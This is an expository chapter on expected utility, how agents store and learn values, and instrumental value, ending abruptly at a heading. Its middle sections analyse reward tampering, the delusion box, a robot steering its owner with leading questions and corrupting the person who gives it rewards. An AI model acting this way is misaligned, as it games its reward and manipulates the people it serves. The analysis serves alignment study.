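This construction assumes that the traveller judges lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that four conditions on preferences are enough to guarantee it:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the order, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
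- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when we mix both with the same chance of some third thing C.

An agent's preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes meet these conditions if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function $u$. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The holiday example shows why the conditions lead to averaging. By Continuity, Bangkok is as good as a gamble with a 0.75 chance of Cardiff and a 0.25 chance of Amsterdam. By Independence, we can replace Bangkok with that gamble inside a larger one. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is therefore as good as a 0.375 chance of Cardiff and a 0.625 chance of Amsterdam. Any gamble can be reduced like this to a single chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, and that chance is the gamble's expected utility on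 the scale from 0 to 1.

Continuity looks doubtful when one of the outcomes is terrible. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death for \$10, but the same people would cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a \$10 note. The usual defence of Transitivity is that a trader could charge an agent with circular preferences for a series of swaps that leaves it with what it had at the start, minus the money it paid.

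The best-known objection to Independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a version with 100 tickets, people first choose between \$2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay \$2,500, 66 pay \$2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain \$2,400. They then choose between 33 tickets that pay \$2,500 and 34 that pay \$2,400, with the rest paying nothing, and many take the \$2,500. If we set the utility of nothing to 0, the first choice requires

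$$u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500).$$

The second choice requires the opposite, so no utility function over amounts of money fits both.

One reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed \$2,400 may be worse than winning nothing otherwise, and a utility function can give the two outcomes different numbers. This makes the choices Allais described consistent with the theorem, but the theorem excludes fewer patterns of choice as we divide outcomes more finely.

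The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later proved a related result for agents that rely on their own beliefs. If their preferences meet his conditions, an observer can recover both their probabilities and their utilities from their choices. Neither result specifies what an agent should want or how it could store what it wants.

### Why an agent would store numbers

Pollock considers how much memory an agent would need to store its ranking as a list of all combinations of features in order of preference. Some combinations would need no entry. If the agent doesn't care about the colour of a bowl, ice cream in a blue bowl ranks the same as ice cream. But combinations of features it does care about could fall anywhere in the order, so they would need their own entries. Pollock supposes that people care about at least 150 simple features, and calculates that the list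 would need at least $2^{300}$ entries, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. He cites an estimate that the human brain can store about $10^9$ bits.

Pollock calculates that an agent that stores values as numbers and adds them needs only about 300 entries, plus one for each exception. An agent that only ranks outcomes can't add them. If it knows only that it prefers a walk to ice cream and ice cream to sunshine, it can't tell whether ice cream and sunshine together would be better than the walk. With values of 7, 5 and 3 it can, because 5 + 3 is more than 7.

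Pollock's figure of $2^{300}$ is too high. He appears to count each of the 150 features twice, once as present and once as absent, and then to count every subset of those 300 items, including subsets in which the same feature is both present and absent. If each feature can be present, absent or unmentioned, there are $3^{150}$ combinations, about $4 \times 10^{71}$. If every feature must be marked present or absent, there are $2^{150}$, about $10^{45}$. Even the smallest of these numbers is far more than a brain or a computer could store, so the correction doesn't affect the conclusion.

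A stronger objection is that an agent could compute an order from a short rule, without a list or any addition. It could compare outcomes by safety first, then by cost, then by comfort, using each later criterion only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. But then the slightest difference in safety would outweigh any difference in cost. No saving could justify even a one-in-a-billion risk of injury, so the agent would violate the Continuity condition. An agent that trades its aims off against each other needs something closer to Pollock's numbers.

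Adding also requires a fixed starting point, which cardinal utility doesn't provide. On the holiday scales, Amsterdam could be 0 or 1. Pollock deals with this by defining the value of a feature $P$ in a context $C$ as the difference it makes:

$$V(P \mid C) = V(P \,\&\, C) - V(C).$$

Any constant added to the whole scale cancels out of the difference.

To find the value of a combination, Pollock's agent adds the values of its parts unless it has stored an exception. For example, a dish of ice cream is worth 5 and a pickle is worth −2, but the agent has stored a value of −1 for eating both in the wrong order. When it evaluates that sequence on a sunny day, it uses the −1 instead of the 5 and the −2, then adds 3 for the sunshine to get 2.

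Two exceptions can overlap. Suppose the agent has also stored a value of 9 for ice cream with chocolate sauce. For a pickle followed by ice cream with sauce, adding −1 and 9 would count the ice cream twice, so the agent subtracts its separate value:

$$V = -1 + 9 - 5 = 3.$$

If the agent knows that pickle and chocolate sauce taste terrible together, it stores a value for all three together, which overrides this result. With more than two overlapping exceptions, it subtracts what each pair shares, adds back what each group of three shares, and so on.

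### Whether features add up

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't imply that an outcome's value is the sum of the values of its features. The theorem concerns outcomes that exclude one another, such as a holiday in Cardiff or one in Amsterdam, while features can occur together. An agent can value a left shoe alone at 0, a right shoe alone at 0 and the pair at 10, and still satisfy all four of the theorem's conditions.

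Pollock defends adding the values of features as a default. When people know a cause has some effect, they assume it will still have that effect in a situation with more going on, unless they know of something that interferes. If a walk usually cheers someone up, they expect it to do so on a day when they have also had good news. This assumption is sensible when one knows little, but it doesn't establish how often the values of features are additive.

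Everyday exceptions to adding are common. A second umbrella is worth less than the first, and an engine is worth little in a car without wheels. Among 150 features there are 11,175 pairs and 551,300 groups of three. An agent could store a separate value for each of these, so it still saves memory as long as most interactions involve only a few features at a time. When many features interact, a short formula may still be enough. For example, a machine's value can depend on all its parts and still be written as "worth 100 if all the parts work, otherwise 0". Pollock's argument therefore supports a compact way to compute values, of which adding is the simplest.

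A more serious weakness of his scheme is that it assigns zero value to any feature without an entry. If a household robot has entries for clean floors but not for vases, it is indifferent to breaking a vase. Better arithmetic can't correct this, because the entries omit the vase's value.

### Where the stored values come from

Pollock thinks a designer can write the entries in only for simple agents in narrow surroundings, because an agent can't value something it has no concept of. To value democracy, for example, it would have to know what a democracy is, which takes a good deal of knowledge about the world. Building in all that knowledge would be an enormous task, and the agent would fail wherever the world differed from what the designer had built in. So the agent has to add entries as it learns, and it must derive them from something.

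An agent that ranks outcomes by its desires can go wrong, because desires can be mistaken. Pollock imagines a woman who longs to travel abroad. When she does, the flights bore her, she hates the food, and the crowds of strangers frighten her. Her desire rested on a false prediction of how much she would enjoy travelling. She may even sincerely keep telling people she likes travel, because she hasn't noticed that she never enjoys it.

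In Pollock's account, what finally corrects her is how much she likes the situation she is in, a feeling that rises and falls over time. If $\ell(t)$ is its strength at time $t$, the value of a course of events from $t_0$ to $t_1$ is the total

$$V = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \ell(t)\, dt.$$

Two hours at the dentist at a strength of −3, followed by 100 hours without a toothache at a strength of 0.1, add up to (2 × −3) + (100 × 0.1) = 4.

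Each stored entry is then an estimate of how much liking a feature will cause, so only the liking has intrinsic value. At first, liking responds to bodily states such as hunger and pain, which require no concepts. Beliefs come to influence it later, through conditioning. People can't observe numerical values for these feelings, but Pollock likens comparing them to judging that one line is twice as long as another, which people can do by eye.

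Pollock supports this account by argument rather than experiment, and he admits that conditioning is a crude way to get from hunger to democracy. The account also faces another difficulty. If only liking has intrinsic value, an agent should produce it by any available means. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that can make the world seem any way its user chooses. Pollock wants to construct a unified theory of physics, and the machine could convince him that he had. He would refuse to use it, because he wants the theory rather than the belief that he has it. He therefore revises the account so that a situation's value depends on how much the agent would like it if fully and accurately informed about it.

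### Signals, observations and the world

An artificial agent raises the same issue in a form that we can calculate. Suppose a cleaning robot has a camera, and a detector gives it a reward of 1 if the picture shows no dirt and 0 if it does. The room is dirty. The robot can clean, which succeeds with probability 0.9. It can put a cover over its camera, since a black picture shows no dirt. Or it can rewire the detector to send 1 whatever the picture shows. The expected utility of each action depends on what the utility function applies to:

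| Action | Utility 1 for a reward of 1 | Utility 1 for a picture without dirt | Utility 1 for a clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cover the camera | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewire the detector | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that values pictures covers the camera. One that values reward ranks covering the camera and rewiring the detector equally. Only the robot that values the state of the room, as predicted by its world model, will clean. All three have the same world model and correctly predict that the room will stay dirty if they cover the camera, but the state of the room doesn't affect the utility the first two assign.

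A robot with the wrong kind of utility function can still behave well for a long time. If the cover fell off half the time, covering the camera would be worth only 0.5, and the robot that values pictures would clean instead. It would stop cleaning once it found a cover that stayed on more than 90% of the time.

Reward tampering means raising the reward by interfering with how it is produced or delivered. Let $u(s)$ be the reward that the designer intends for state $s$, and let $d$ be whatever happens to that number on its way to the agent, which receives

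$$r = d(u(s)).$$

In a robot that works as intended, $d$ leaves every number unchanged. But $d$ is made of wires and programs in the world, so the agent may be able to alter it. If the agent makes $d$ turn every number into the maximum, it receives the maximum reward in every state.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed this problem with an imaginary device called a delusion box. All the agent's observations pass through the box, and the agent can program it to change them in any way. Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent, all modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward but would need unlimited computing power. One sought reward, another a goal defined by observations, another correct predictions of the next observation, and the last knowledge. Ring and Orseau argued that all except the knowledge-seeking agent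 would use the box. That agent looks for observations it considered improbable, so it has little to gain from inputs it has written itself.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their argument for the reward-seeking agent. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward it can earn honestly, where the maximum is 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$. Ignoring it is worth at most $\bar{r}P + (1 - P)$, even if the agent would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box whenever

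$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}.$$

It needs to be about 91% sure that the box exists if it can earn 0.9 honestly, and about 67% sure if it can earn only 0.5. It can become almost certain by exploring.

Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. They also apply only to agents that predict their future reward and choose actions to increase it. If reward only shaped a system's behavior during training, the system may not aim to increase reward, just as a rat that runs a maze by habit may not be pursuing food.

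### Utilities over a learned world model

Hibbard proposes to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its past actions and observations, and then applies the utility function to the states in that model. If $h$ is the history of actions and observations, $q$ the model, and $z$ a possible history of the world's hidden states, then

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

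The history has to include actions. If the robot covers its camera, the black picture that follows is no evidence that the room is clean, but the robot can recognise this only if it takes into account that it covered the camera.

In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent can see a switch that stays on or off for four steps and then takes a new random position. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it can be certain of three predictions in every four and has an even chance of getting the other right, so it averages (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. It can also replace what it sees with any picture it chooses, but it would then lose track of the switch and average 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

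The agent in this example protects its view because it needs accurate information to score well. Hibbard points out that it would not have this need in a fully predictable world that it had already learned. Blinding itself there would neither raise nor lower its score. He also describes his result as a demonstration by example, not a proof for a broad class of agents.

Hibbard proves that an agent that can rewrite its own program will not give itself a utility function that the delusion box satisfies. The proof assumes that the agent changes its program only for a strict improvement, discounts the future at a constant rate, and runs a program that the environment can't read or alter. The agent judges the change by its current utility function. For example, a robot that values clean rooms predicts that, if it came to value pictures, it would cover its camera and leave the room dirty. Its current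 utility function assigns 0 to that future and 0.9 to cleaning.

The proposal depends on the model being right about the agent's senses. A robot that doesn't realise a cover is blocking its camera would take the black image as evidence that the floor is clean. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious accidents anyway. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, may shoot themselves. Hibbard's point holds for large errors, but a model can predict floors and furniture well and still be wrong about the camera.

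A utility function over world states doesn't help either if it picks out the wrong states. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, consider a very powerful machine whose goal is pleasure, defined as anything that functions as a reward signal. It could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each running its own signal at the highest possible level. The machine would be pursuing the goal its designers gave it, which counts those signals as valuable, rather than tampering with its own reward.

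### Agents that learn what to value

Because it is so hard to write down the right utility function, Daniel Dewey suggested in 2011 that an agent should start with a pool of candidates and learn which of them to trust. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, such an agent weights each possible future by its probability and by the probabilities that it would then give to the candidate functions:

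$$EU(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

Suppose the cleaning robot finds a half-finished jigsaw on the floor. It estimates a 50% chance that its owner wants the floor clear, in which case putting the puzzle away has a utility of 1. Otherwise she wants to finish it, and putting it away has a utility of −4. Leaving it has a utility of 0 either way. Putting it away without asking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5. The robot may also be able to ask her first, which reduces utility by 0.1, and put the puzzle away only if she agrees. It then chooses to ask, because asking has the highest expected utility, 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4.

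But the robot can also influence the answer. Suppose it knows a leading question to which she always replies, "Yes, clear it away." If the robot treats any "yes" as settling what she wants, the leading question is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the robot prefers it to the honest one. It will then, half the time, destroy a puzzle she wanted to finish. If the robot instead treats her reply as evidence about a fact that its question can't change, it learns nothing from the leading question, because she would say yes in any case. The leading question is then worth −0.1, so the robot asks the honest one.

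Many proposals for learning values define the right utility function as whatever a process of instruction produces. An agent that can steer this process can therefore choose its own utility function. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when certain kinds of agent have an incentive to do so, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such incentive.

The robot might also change the person who gives the scores. Suppose it could drug its owner so that she would give any room a score of 1. If the robot evaluates the future by the scores she would give then, drugging her is worth 1 and cleaning 0.9, as in the camera example. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator. His solution is to have people evaluate outcomes that occur at a different time. By the owner's values today, a dirty room with a drugged owner is worth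 0 at most. But people also change their values for good reasons, and a robot that always used last year's values would ignore what its owner had learned since. Hibbard therefore also discusses systems that adapt as humanity's values develop.

### When the model's concepts change

An agent that values world states has to identify those states in its model. This is easy for a chess program, because the programmers supply both the model of the board and the definition of a win. An agent that learns its own model starts with a utility function but hasn't yet learned the concepts the function refers to. Hibbard's agents therefore start with descriptions, in words, pictures or numbers, and look for parts of the learned model that match. The utility function "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise" works only if the agent can identify both John Smith and his health. If nothing in the model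 matches, or several things do, the agent has no definite goal. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that will match, but accepts that the method fails in arbitrary environments.

A match can also fail later, when the agent's model changes. Suppose the cleaning robot's first model has a single variable for whether the floor is dirty, and its utility function gives 1 when that variable is off. With better sensors, it learns a model that replaces this variable with separate ones for dust, stains, shadows and bacteria. If the robot counts only dust and stains as dirt, it can clean as before. If it also counts shadows, it may try to keep the lights on at noon. If it counts bacteria, no action ever produces a clean floor, so every action has a utility of 0 and the robot has no reason to prefer cleaning to breaking the furniture. The new model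 is more accurate, but it doesn't determine which of these definitions of dirt is right.

Writers on AI alignment call this an ontological crisis. People go through milder versions. Someone who wants to be buried with their ancestors may learn that the family graves were moved long ago, and then has to decide whether they cared about the place or about being near their ancestors. They can draw on their other feelings and ask other people. An agent whose values consist entirely of one function defined over its old concepts has nothing else to guide that decision unless its designers have provided it.

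The concepts an agent uses to represent outcomes can also affect what it values, even before a utility function ranks those outcomes. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that the values of humans and other animals lie partly in how they divide up the possibilities. A robot whose model has only "wet floor" and "dry floor" can't prefer spilled water to spilled bleach, whatever its utility function.

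Pollock's account of liking avoids part of this problem. An agent can discover that its picture of the outside world was wrong, but its internal structure stays the same, so a designer can build in values that refer to the agent's internal states. A reward signal has the same advantage, because the number 1 means the same to the robot before and after it learns about bacteria. But internal states are also the easiest thing for a delusion box or a rewired detector to produce. Pollock's correction is to consider what the agent would like if it were fully informed, which removes the appeal of the experience machine. To apply this correction, however, the agent has to work out the true situation using only the concepts it has.

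Hibbard argues that a reward signal requires the large assumption that it accurately indicates what the agent should be doing, although some designers might prefer it because it seems to require no assumptions about the world. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares describes the general danger as a poor fit between human intentions and their formal specification. A utility function over world states can fit badly because the agent's concepts differ from its designers' or change as it learns, and so can a reward signal, because the agent can obtain it without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

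## Deriving instrumental value from intrinsic value

A utility function or a reward signal gives an agent its intrinsic values. The agent has to derive the instrumental value of things like keys, bus tickets and vaccinations from those intrinsic values.

The basic expected-utility formula does not represent instrumental value, so there is none to derive. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of throwing a rock to knock an apple off a branch. In the formula, throwing the rock is an action, the apple on the ground is an outcome, and a single probability connects them. The formula has no term for the rock's flight or the blow to the branch, so neither can have a value.

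An agent can assign instrumental value to events when its world model represents how events lead to other events. Suppose the agent wants an apple on a branch, and a hard blow to the branch will bring the apple down whether it comes from a rock, a stick or a ladder. The agent can then plan in two stages, first working out that a blow is enough and then finding a way to deliver one. The blow has instrumental value because it leads to the apple. The apple may also have only instrumental value, for instance if the agent wants to bake it in a pie and sell the pie.

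As with the penicillin, these values change with the agent's beliefs. If the agent learns that someone has wired the apple to the branch, the blow loses its value. Instrumental value therefore depends on what the agent predicts, while intrinsic value comes from how it ranks outcomes.

An agent therefore doesn't need a separate intrinsic value for every useful thing. A creature that cared only about spreading its genes would eat if it could foresee that starving would end its chances of reproducing. Some people suppose it would starve because it wouldn't value eating intrinsically, but they overlook eating's instrumental value. Drivers likewise open car doors when they need to get in or out, without valuing open doors intrinsically.

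### Passing value back along a chain

The standard way to calculate such values is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. One form of it gives the value function of a fixed policy. Another form assumes that the agent takes the best action at every step, and counts each reward when the agent arrives in the state that provides it:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\,r(s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big].$$

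In this form, the value of a state covers only the rewards still to come.

Suppose a robot can pick up a key, use it to open a door, and take a prize from the room behind. The prize gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. The other steps give no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. We calculate the values backwards from the prize:

| State | Next state | Reward on arrival | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
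| Door open | Prize | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 |
| Holding the key | Door open | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Start | Holding the key | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

The robot gets no reward for the key itself, so the value of holding it, 9, is entirely instrumental. If the lock jammed 20% of the time and a jam ended the task, the value of holding the key would fall to 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 and the value of the start to 6.48, while the prize would still be worth 10.

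A state's Bellman value counts all the reward that follows it, including reward the agent would have received anyway, so a state can have a high value without contributing anything. Suppose workmen leave a window open, and the robot can now reach the prize in one step from the start, with or without the key. The start and the state of holding the key are then both worth 10. The key is now useless, but the state of holding it has a higher value than before.

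### Counting only the difference an event makes

A second formula leaves out whatever would have happened anyway. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, defines the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is its intrinsic value and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the further outcomes it affects. Here an "outcome" can be an intermediate event, such as being vaccinated. The impact of $o$ on $x$ is the expected value from $x$ if $o$ occurs, minus the expected value from $x$ if it doesn't:

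$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big].$$

The symbol $\neg$ means "not". Because the probabilities of $x$ and $\neg x$ add up to 1, this simplifies to

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x) - V(\neg x)\big]\,\big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)\big].$$

The impact is therefore how much $x$ matters, multiplied by how much $o$ changes its probability.

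In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets vaccinated to avoid the flu. Suppose the injection has an intrinsic value of −1 because it hurts, the flu has a value of −10, and staying well has a value of 0. The vaccine reduces her risk of flu from 0.4 to 0.1. The vaccine's impact is −10 × (0.1 − 0.4) = 3, so vaccination is worth −1 + 3 = 2 to her. For someone who is already immune, the impact is 0, so vaccination is worth −1.

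We can compare this with the undiscounted totals from a Bellman calculation. The second row describes someone whose risk is 0.1 with or without the vaccine.

| Person | Risk without vaccine | Risk with vaccine | Bellman total without vaccine | Bellman total with vaccine | Value of vaccination by the Impact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miriam | 0.4 | 0.1 | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| Partly protected | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
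| Immune | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Miriam and the partly protected person have the same Bellman total after vaccination, since both then face the same risk. The Impact formula gives them different values, because the vaccine helps only Miriam. Both methods lead to the same decisions in this example, since the Impact value equals the difference between the Bellman totals with and without vaccination. An agent can choose by comparing totals, but it needs the difference to know what it gains from a particular event.

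The sum in the Impact formula can count an effect twice. If the −10 for flu already includes a week's lost wages, listing lost wages as another effect of vaccination would count them again. The sum should therefore cover only the immediate effects of $o$, and the values of those effects should include any later ones. Adding impacts also fails when effects interact. For example, if an errand brings home a left shoe and a right shoe, each worthless without the other, adding their separate values misses the value of the pair.

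### Why correlation is not enough

The probabilities in the simple version of the formula can mislead an agent even when they are accurate. In a hospital with equal numbers of nurses and office workers, vaccination might reduce a nurse's risk of flu from 0.7 to 0.2 and an office worker's from 0.1 to 0. For a randomly chosen staff member, it would then reduce the risk from 0.4 to 0.1, as it does for Miriam.

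But suppose 90% of the nurses get vaccinated and only 10% of the office workers. Most vaccinated people are then nurses, and their flu rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.18.$$

Most unvaccinated people are office workers, and their rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.16.$$

An agent that put these two rates into the formula would value vaccination at −1 − 10 × (0.18 − 0.16) = −1.2 and advise against it, even though the vaccine protects everyone who takes it.

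De Font-Reaulx's remedy is to replace $o$ with $do(o)$, using an operator from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent imagines making $o$ happen while leaving the causes of $o$ as they were. For example, vaccinating a colleague doesn't make her a nurse, even though learning that she is vaccinated is evidence that she is one. When the agent evaluates $do(o)$, it uses the risks of 0.1 and 0.4 and gets the correct value of 2. De Font-Reaulx also suggests replacing ordinary conditional probabilities with the probability that $x$ would occur if $o$ were to occur, to ensure that the link is causal.

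The formula's developer wanted it to help AI systems predict values that people have never shown in their behaviour. For example, he has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows that he values his health can infer that he wouldn't want one there. A plain utility function can record that Miriam values both vaccination and freedom from flu, but not that she values vaccination because it helps her avoid flu. A program that learns rewards from behaviour may then treat vaccination as rewarding in itself.

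Derived values also inherit mistakes from the beliefs used to derive them. Someone may smoke only because they wrongly believe that smoking barely affects their health. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI assistant should help this person get what they want now or what they would want if they knew the facts.

### Ways to store or recompute value

Both formulas define instrumental value, but an agent still needs a way to get the right number when it acts. It can recompute the number each time, store it, or store the reasons for it. Many agents combine these methods.

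| Method | Where intrinsic value sits | Where instrumental value sits | Can the agent tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | In the reward or utility function | Nowhere until the agent computes it from its world model | Yes |
| Cached values | In the reward the agent receives as it learns | In the stored values, mixed with any intrinsic value | Not from the stored values |
| Explicit subgoals | In the top-level goals | In the subgoals, which have links to the goals they serve | Yes, while the links are intact |
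| Mixtures | In the reward function | Partly in plans and partly in stored values | Only as far as it plans |

An agent can learn cached values without a world model. In temporal-difference learning, a common method, it adjusts the value of each state it leaves, using the reward it has just received and the stored value of the state it has reached:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r(s') + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big].$$

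The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how far each experience moves the stored value. If all values start at 0, the robot's first trip to the prize raises only the value of the open door. The second trip raises the value of holding the key, because the value of the open door is now above 0. The value of the start first rises on the third trip. After enough trips, the stored values approach the correct 8.1, 9 and 10.

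The robot ends up with the same numbers as a planner, but it doesn't store the reasons for them. The robot holding the key stores a 9, and a robot that expected a reward of 9 on its next step and nothing afterwards would store the same number.

We can tell a planner from a caching robot by removing the prize. When a planner learns that the prize has gone, it changes the reward at the end of the chain to 0, recalculates, and gets 0 for the key. It doesn't have to visit the room. A caching robot can't use the news, because it has no model in which to record it. It has to go through the chain and find the room empty, perhaps several times. With a step size of 0.5, its stored values change as follows:

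| Trips since the prize was removed | Start | Holding the key | Door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.09 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5.57 | 2.81 | 0.63 |

The key keeps its full value through the first disappointing trip because the robot updates that value before it finds the room empty. The error lasts longest at the starting point, where the robot decides whether to set out. Similarly, if someone changed the lock, a planner that learned the key no longer fits would drop the key's value to 0 at once, while the caching robot would have to try the door first.

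The same error returns if a planner stops its search early and uses a learned value for the rest, as MuZero does. Suppose our robot, holding the key, looks one step ahead and relies on its stored value of 10 for the open door. It still values the key at 0.9 × 10 = 9, even if its model includes the prize's removal. If it looks two steps ahead, its search reaches the empty room and it values the key at 0.

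### Subgoals that inherit their value

A third method is to store intermediate goals together with the reasons for them. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a design in which each child goal inherits its desirability from its parent goal, the goal it is expected to lead to. "Open the door" is a child goal of "get into the car", which is a child goal of "drive to work". The chain ends in a "supergoal", which has intrinsic value.

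In his example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has a desirability of 8.94, so A has an advantage of 14.81. An event E that has an 83% chance of leading to A becomes a child goal of A and inherits 83% of the advantage, or 12.29. Suppose one of the goals that A serves later becomes less desirable, and A's desirability falls from 23.75 to 19. A's advantage then falls to 10.06, and E's desirability falls to 8.35. The agent can update E's desirability without trying E again because it has stored the link between E and A.

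This calculation assumes that A won't happen without E. If A had a 50% chance of happening anyway, E would raise the chance by only 33 percentage points, and the Impact formula would give E a value of 0.33 × 14.81 = 4.89.

Inheriting desirability through a chain of steps can also go wrong even when each step normally leads to the next. Buying a train ticket from a stranger normally gives you a ticket, and having a ticket normally lets you travel. But if the stranger is a forger, buying from them never lets you travel. An agent that passed desirability from travelling to the ticket and then to the purchase would overvalue the purchase. Yudkowsky's agent should notice the exception, because "desirability" in his design means only that something is expected to lead to the supergoal.

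Yudkowsky calls a goal system "cleanly causal" if we can describe it completely in terms of decisions, supergoals and beliefs. The subgoals are then just beliefs about which events lead to which others, stored because they save computation. With enough computing power, the agent could delete all of them and evaluate each action directly by its effect on the supergoals. He compares subgoals to the pieces in chess. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in 1997, counted pieces when it evaluated positions, though only winning mattered.

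Programmers may want an AI to pursue something before it can see the point. They might want it to be curious, for example, because curiosity leads to discoveries. They could make curiosity a supergoal, but the AI would then stay curious even where curiosity did harm. Yudkowsky proposes that they tell the AI about the link instead, and let it treat their statement as evidence. In his illustration, the AI starts with a 10% probability that curiosity leads to discoveries. If this is true, it expects the programmers to tell it so 90% of the time. If it is false, it expects them to claim it by mistake once in 10,000 times. When they make the claim, the probability becomes

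$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.999.$$

Curiosity now has instrumental value, which it will lose if the AI finds that curiosity produces nothing useful. The method depends heavily on the AI's trust in its programmers, and its reasons for trusting them also come partly from what they have told it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is circular, but points out that the AI can test their other statements.

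### Outcome devaluation in animals

Psychologists use a version of the missing-prize test to find out whether an animal acts for an outcome or from habit. The question goes back to a disagreement between Edward Thorndike, who thought that reward strengthens a response to a situation, and Edward Tolman, who thought that animals learn what their actions lead to. Tolman's theory implies that a rat that presses a lever for food should press less if it stops wanting the food or if the lever stops producing it (Drummond and Niv, 2024). The first change affects the outcome's value and the second affects the causal link, so an animal that derives the lever's value from the food's should respond to both.

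*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams that tested the first prediction. He trained animals to work for food on a simple task such as pressing a lever. He then gave them the food with lithium chloride, which made them feel sick, so they developed an aversion to the food. When he returned them to the task, animals with only moderate training responded less.

In such experiments, pressing produces no food during the final test. If it did, the animal could learn that pressing leads to something unpleasant, and even an animal that relies only on cached values would gradually stop. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* explains that a control group goes through a similar procedure with a different food. Any general effect of sickness or a full stomach then applies to both groups.

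Daw, Niv and Dayan reviewed the results in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). After moderate training, rats press less for food they no longer want, as a planner would. After extensive training on one lever and one food, they keep pressing at about the same rate, as an agent with cached values would. If the rats have two actions that produce two different foods, though, they still avoid the action for the unwanted food even after extensive training.

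The distance between an action and the food may also matter. After pressing the lever, a rat has to put its head into a tray to collect the pellet. Even after long training, rats seem to enter the tray less when they no longer want the food. Daw and colleagues find this evidence less persuasive. In the experiment they show, the effect was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the control animals with two groups that had brain damage.

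The brain damage studies suggest that rats have separate systems for planning and habit. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task fairly normally but never form the habit. They keep responding to changes in the food's value however long they train. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, in the front of the brain, act from habit even after only moderate training. Each system can apparently take over when the other is missing.

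Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever system is less uncertain about an action's value. In their model, a planner learns faster because it can apply each new experience to every state in its model at once, while a cache passes the information back one step at a time. The planner therefore controls behaviour early in training. But each extra step of search adds some error, which a cache avoids by looking up a stored value. After long training, the cache becomes more reliable for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, while the planner remains more reliable for entering the tray, which is one step away. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, so the cached values stay uncertain for longer.

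This explains four results with one principle. However, Daw and colleagues already knew those results when they fitted the account to them, and they aimed for a qualitative explanation instead of a close numerical match. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* presents a rival account in which the animal balances the accuracy of planning against the time it takes. In its simulation, an agent learns to press a lever for food with a reward of 1, and the reward for the food then changes to −1. Both accounts treat habit as a sensible way to economize, so the rats' continued lever pressing isn't enough on its own to show which account is right.

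### Outcome devaluation in people

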